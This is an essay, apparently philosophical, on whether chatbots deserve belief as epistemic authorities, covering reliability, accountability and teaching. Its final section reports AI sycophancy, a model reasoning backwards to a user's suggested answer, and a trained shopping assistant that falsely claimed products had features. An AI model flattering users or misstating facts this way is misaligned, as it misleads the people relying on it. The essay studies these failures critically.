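Someone who has heard that a chatbot bullshits still has to decide whether to believe its next answer. An epistemic authority is a source whose word gives others good reason to believe a claim. For example, a customer who asks a pharmacist whether two medicines are safe together usually has only the pharmacist's word as a reason to believe the answer.

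One reason for this kind of belief is the speaker's reliable record. Jonghyeon Kim and Nathan Ballantyne observe in the online journal Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective that experts are by definition more reliable about their subject than laypeople, which gives laypeople good reason to defer to them. The other is that the speaker vouches for what she says and others can hold her to it. The pharmacist has to give reasons if asked, and she could lose her licence for carelessness.

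With people, the two grounds for trust, a track record and accountability, usually go together. But an old barometer may have predicted storms accurately for decades, even though it can't vouch for its readings. A stranger who says that the bridge ahead is closed has to answer for it if she made it up, even if the driver knows nothing of her record. A chatbot has a record of sorts, and its answers are worded as if it were vouching for them, although it can't be held to them.

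Philosophers also disagree about how far deference should go. Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's word should replace the hearer's own reasons instead of being added to them. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) discusses this view and criticism of it. Suppose a walker who has checked a field guide is 80% sure that a mushroom is poisonous. He describes it to a source that is right about such questions 90% of the time, and the source says it is edible. If this answer replaces his own reasons, he should put the chance of poison at 10%. If he combines the answer with his own reasons, and the errors in the two are independent, the odds of poison fall from 4:1 to 4:9, a chance of about 31%.

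A walker can reasonably replace their own judgment with that of a fungi expert who is holding the mushroom, because the expert has already taken account of whatever the walker noticed. A chatbot that has read a two-line description hasn't taken account of everything the walker noticed, so even people who accept chatbots as authorities should usually weigh a chatbot's answers against other evidence.

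### The case for artificial authorities

On the standard view, an authority on a subject knows or understands much more about it than novices do. Language models seem to fail this test, because knowledge requires belief and models arguably have no beliefs. Yet the philosopher Rico Hauswald (2025) pointed out that people relate to language models in several of the ways that novices relate to experts. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, sets out the three responses Hauswald considered. We could deny that models are authorities, grant that they have mental states such as beliefs, or change the standard view so that models qualify.

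Hauswald changes the standard view. On his account, users defer to a model when they take its outputs as strong enough signs of what is true to adopt the attitude those outputs suggest. The outputs are suitable for this insofar as they "bear a reliable relationship to the truth values" of the claims. A model therefore needs only a reliable record and doesn't have to believe or vouch for anything. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) places Hauswald among the philosophers who revise human-centred concepts to fit AI.

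He may have revised this concept too far, since a good barometer also seems to meet the new standard. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that even a highly accurate AI system has no genuine expertise, and opposes the idea that its accuracy could oblige people to rely on it. This seems right about expertise, since we expect experts to explain their judgments and notice when a case is unusual, which accuracy alone doesn't guarantee. But even without settling whether a chatbot is an expert, someone reading its answer still needs to know whether to believe it.

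Mizrahi offers two arguments against Hauswald. The first is that if language models are bullshit machines, we shouldn't treat them as authorities "worthy of our epistemic respect". The second is that we shouldn't treat them as such authorities because they can't take responsibility for their outputs or be held accountable for them.

The first argument starts from a disputed description of language models, which has become harder to defend as developers train them on tasks with checkable answers. Even if the description is correct, Mizrahi still needs to show that a bullshit machine doesn't deserve to be believed. That link looks weak because a bullshit machine could be reliable, a possibility raised in the title of Hauswald's reply, "Why Shouldn't There be Reliable 'Bullshit Machines'?", which appeared in the same journal in early 2026.

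### Indifferent but reliable

Among people, indifference to truth is a good sign of unreliability, because being right usually takes effort. Someone who doesn't care whether a bridge is open won't check. But this is a pattern in human behavior, and it may not hold when something other than the speaker's own concern for truth keeps what they say accurate.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes a teacher who believes in biblical creation but teaches evolution accurately, because she thinks she has a duty to present what the evidence supports. Her pupils can learn the facts from her even though she doesn't believe them. She takes her duty seriously, but a bored colleague who read out the same lesson without caring whether it was true would pass on the same facts, because the people who wrote it did care.

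Sincerity, meanwhile, is no guarantee of accuracy. Most of the doctors who bled patients for fevers believed that it helped.

Flenady and Sparrow call AI systems bullshitters but accept that the charge isn't about accuracy. They allow that the systems' outputs may match the world, "perhaps even for the most part", and may play some role in justifying beliefs. If the charge is right, we can't believe a model's answer on the grounds that the model was trying to get it right, but its record of accuracy may still give us a reason to believe it.

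Another of Lackey's cases suggests that a speaker can be right without giving the listener knowledge. Jill tells Phil that she saw an orca while boating. She did see one, but she is starting a whale-watching business and would have said so even if she hadn't. Lackey concludes that Phil doesn't know there was an orca. The blogger rodney suggests that AI outputs may be similar, because a model would have given a confident answer whatever the facts were.

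This is true of a model's confidence, but not always of its answer. If France had moved its capital to Lyon in 1950, the training text would reflect that, and a model asked for the capital would presumably answer "Lyon". But ChatGPT might have told the same story about John Major and the pond whether or not he had ever fallen in. The comparison with Jill therefore fits answers about poorly documented subjects much better than answers in general.

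Computer-checked proofs show how little a speaker's attitude can matter. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof, found by about 10,000 AI agents, that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, published by Live Science that month, reports a dispute over whether OpenAI took up the method of the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, which OpenAI denies. The dispute affects who deserves credit, but not whether the theorem is true. A proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so the proof's authority comes from the check, and mathematicians don't have to trust the agents or OpenAI about the steps.

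However, this assurance covers only what the program checked, so people still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. If a chatbot told a student that the September proof also covered fluids with no outside force acting on them, the student would be relying on the chatbot's word alone.

Nobody can check a forecast this way on the day it's made, so people have to go by the forecaster's record. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares people and bots on questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. A team of ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, which is a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025. Someone who trusted only the professionals, because bots don't care about the truth, would be giving up forecasts that did about as well.

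This is good evidence that an indifferent source could deserve belief, but forecasting is an unusually favourable case for two reasons. Events eventually settle every question, so a bot can't build a good record by sounding right. Forecasters also give probabilities, and if events that a bot gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, users know roughly how much to rely on each forecast. Most chatbot answers come with no such number. The result also concerns the combined forecasts of the ten best bots, which may be much better than an ordinary chatbot's answer to a question about the next election.

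### One answer from a good record

A good overall record may not justify believing a particular answer. Suppose a chatbot is right about 99% of questions on well-documented subjects but only 59% of questions on obscure ones. If 90% of the questions people ask it are of the first kind, it is right 95% of the time overall. Someone who asks about a little-known local politician and relies on the 95% figure will be much too confident. People may also turn to a chatbot when they can't find something elsewhere. If half of a user's questions are obscure, the chatbot is right only 79% of the time for her, even though the published 95% figure is accurate.

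The remedy is to rely on a system's track record only for the kind of question it covers, but users often can't tell which kind they are asking. A barometer's owner may learn that it goes wrong in certain weather, but a chatbot's wording gives users much less indication of when it is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models' hedging was barely better than chance at separating their wrong answers from their right ones.

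The danger is smaller when users can judge the answer for themselves. In *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, Landes (2025) argues that people can learn even from bullshit if the matter is within their own "epistemic reach". Landes mentions an AI recommendation to add glue to pizza sauce so that the cheese stays on. Any cook can reject that, and the same cook might recognise a good suggestion about oven temperature. Someone trying to remember the title of a film can ask a chatbot and recognise the right one when it appears. The chatbot doesn't need to be an authority in these cases, because users can check its suggestions against what they already know. A parent asking about a child's dose of medicine is in a much worse position, because she needs an authority and can't tell whether the chatbot is one.

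Some philosophers think that reliability wouldn't be enough to make a language model an authority. Schneider (2025) argues on epistemological grounds that language models do not confer epistemic justification, and lists this among the factors she expects to diminish human autonomy over time. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, takes a more moderate position. Hila thinks language models can reliably pass on information whose basis people have already established, but don't grasp why it is true, and that people who also lack this grasp should at least consistently evaluate how reliable their sources are. Hila's main fear is that reliable models will make people stop trying to understand things, so on this view a more accurate chatbot could do more damage.

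That is a good reason not to rely on a chatbot for everything, especially in one's own field, but a weaker reason to doubt any particular answer. Most people who take antibiotics can't explain how the drugs work, and it would be strange to say they have no justification for believing the instructions on the packet.

A manufacturer, however, is responsible for the instructions. Mizrahi's argument from accountability is stronger here than his argument from bullshit. Sparrow (2025) also argues from machines' lack of accountability, concluding in *The Testimony Gap* that their outputs can justify belief only where people accept responsibility for them.

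Trusting only sources that can be held accountable is too strict as a general rule. Volunteers write Wikipedia, many of them under pseudonyms, and readers usually can't hold them to account for mistakes, but it is often reasonable to believe an article. Accountability isn't sufficient either, since a licensed financial adviser may be wrong year after year. It matters most when users can't check an answer and don't know which track record applies to it. An organisation that will have to pay for its chatbot's mistakes has a reason to look for the questions the chatbot gets wrong, and customers can turn to the organisation when it misses one.

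People can provide this accountability even though the chatbot can't. Air Canada had to compensate Jake Moffatt for its chatbot's wrong answer about fares. If other airlines expect to have to do the same, their customers have somewhat more reason to believe their chatbots' answers about fares, even if the chatbots are indifferent to the truth. A company that tells users to check every answer doesn't vouch for any of them, so users have only the chatbot's track record as a reason to trust it.

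Mizrahi may still be right that models don't deserve "epistemic respect", if that means the standing we give a colleague whose judgment we would let overrule our own. But we can believe a barometer without respecting it in that sense, so his conclusion is compatible with much of what Hauswald wants, which is for users to be able to rely on outputs that reliably indicate the truth.

### Students and the bullshit label

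This dispute matters to universities because they have to tell students how far to trust chatbots. Times Higher Education reported in 2024 that Michael Hicks hoped the word "bullshit" might dissuade students from using an untrustworthy technology. He worried that unprepared students will hand their thinking over to an expensive, "hugely hyped" machine that acts as if it understands, even though the students probably understand the material better than they think. His co-author James Humphries linked students' faith in ChatGPT to a wider belief that technology companies will solve society's problems. Both use the label to counter the authority that chatbots have gained through publicity.

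Andrew Routledge thinks calling language models bullshitters does more harm than good. He argues that it encourages two groups of educators. "Prohibitionists" want to ban AI from assessments and catch offenders with detection software, declarations and interviews. "Diversionists" want assessments in which using AI is impractical, either because it can't yet do the task or because students sit a supervised exam. Routledge cites a 2025 survey in which 88% of undergraduates had used generative AI for an assessment, up from 53% in 2024. He also cites a study in which researchers at the University of Reading submitted AI-generated coursework. Markers failed to detect 94% of it, and it scored about half a degree classification higher than the average student's work.

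Routledge concludes that bans can't work. He expects tasks that defeat AI to become obsolete quickly, and thinks returning to supervised exams would revive problems such as rote learning and anxiety. He prefers "critical inclusion", in which teachers bring AI into their courses, explain how it works and train students to question its outputs. In the journal version, he says the rhetoric of bullshit undermines such efforts to reduce harm and hides opportunities in the technology.

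His figures are good evidence that detection fails, but much weaker evidence about the effects of calling ChatGPT a bullshitter. They don't show that teachers who use the word are more likely to ban ChatGPT, or that students who hear it question ChatGPT's answers less. Hicks hoped the word would put students off. The rise from 53% to 88% suggests it hasn't put off many, but nobody knows what the figure would have been without it.

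Cao's *Don't Be Sorry, Just Declare It* (2025) is also a counterexample. It uses Frankfurt to conclude that ChatGPT is the "Master Bullshit Artist of Our Time", then sets out principles for using it ethically in teaching. The label is therefore compatible with critical inclusion, and a teacher could even use it to motivate that approach. *Bullshit Universities* fits Routledge's fears better. It opposes AI teaching and would confine instruction in using AI to specialised study skills units, so students would learn to question chatbots outside the courses where they need that skill.

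The two sides also seem to disagree about how good AI-written work is. Hicks thought AI was probably why he was seeing more Cs and Ds in the first two years of study, whereas the AI-written coursework at Reading did better than average. Both could be right, because the Reading researchers may have used AI more carefully than hurried students do. And if markers miss most AI-written work, a lecturer who judges it by the essays he recognises will mainly see the bad ones.

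Flenady and Sparrow raise a problem that better answers from chatbots wouldn't solve. They argue that students come to care about a discipline's standards partly because teachers hold them to those standards and let students question them in return. If AI replaces much of this contact with teachers, students may never acquire the skills that Routledge wants them to use on chatbots. Flenady and Sparrow therefore object to calling a chatbot a "tutor" or "collaborator", since both words imply someone who takes responsibility. These flattering terms deserve as much scrutiny as "bullshitter", because beginners have good reason to believe a tutor and may extend that trust to a chatbot described as one.

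### What to do with the next answer

Each vice label suggests a different way of treating a model's answers. Experiments on trust haven't compared the labels' effects on readers, but we can ask what people would do if they took the labels seriously.

"Motivated reasoning" implies a reasoner worth correcting. We might show a biased colleague the evidence she overlooked and expect her to reconsider. A similar approach sometimes works with a model. When Claude worked backwards from a user's suggested answer to the cosine problem, the user could have started a new conversation without the suggestion. But a new conversation wouldn't remove a bias that came from training, as in Howe and Carroll's copies of Llama, so the user would have to consult a different source. The label may also lead readers to trust the written reasoning too much, if they assume that steps which look unbiased must have produced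 the answer.

Sycophancy is a bias that users can allow for by keeping their own opinion out of the question, or by giving less weight to agreement and more to disagreement. Calling a system a bullshitter suggests that users should ignore it altogether. If its claims had no connection with the truth, hearing one would be no reason to believe or disbelieve it.

The shopping assistant that Liang and colleagues trained shows how much the choice of label can matter. It claimed that a product had the desired feature in 97.8% of replies when this was true and 67.9% when it was false. If a customer initially thinks the two cases equally likely, the chance that the product has the feature rises only to 59% when the chatbot claims it does, but falls to about 6% when the chatbot doesn't. A customer who dismissed the chatbot as a bullshitter would lose little by ignoring its claims that products have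 the feature, but would also miss strong evidence when a product probably lacks it. A customer who thought the chatbot was biased towards good news would discount those claims but still take notice when it didn't make one.

Like Wyatt, Routledge wants words for particular faulty outputs. He suggests "botsplaining" for explanations that seem confident but have no basis, and "botlicking" for sycophantic responses. Using these narrower words would avoid criticising good answers, but a user has to recognise that an explanation is baseless before calling it botsplaining, and a beginner reading a fluent paragraph usually can't. A general warning is still useful for beginners, particularly if it lists the kinds of question the model often gets wrong.
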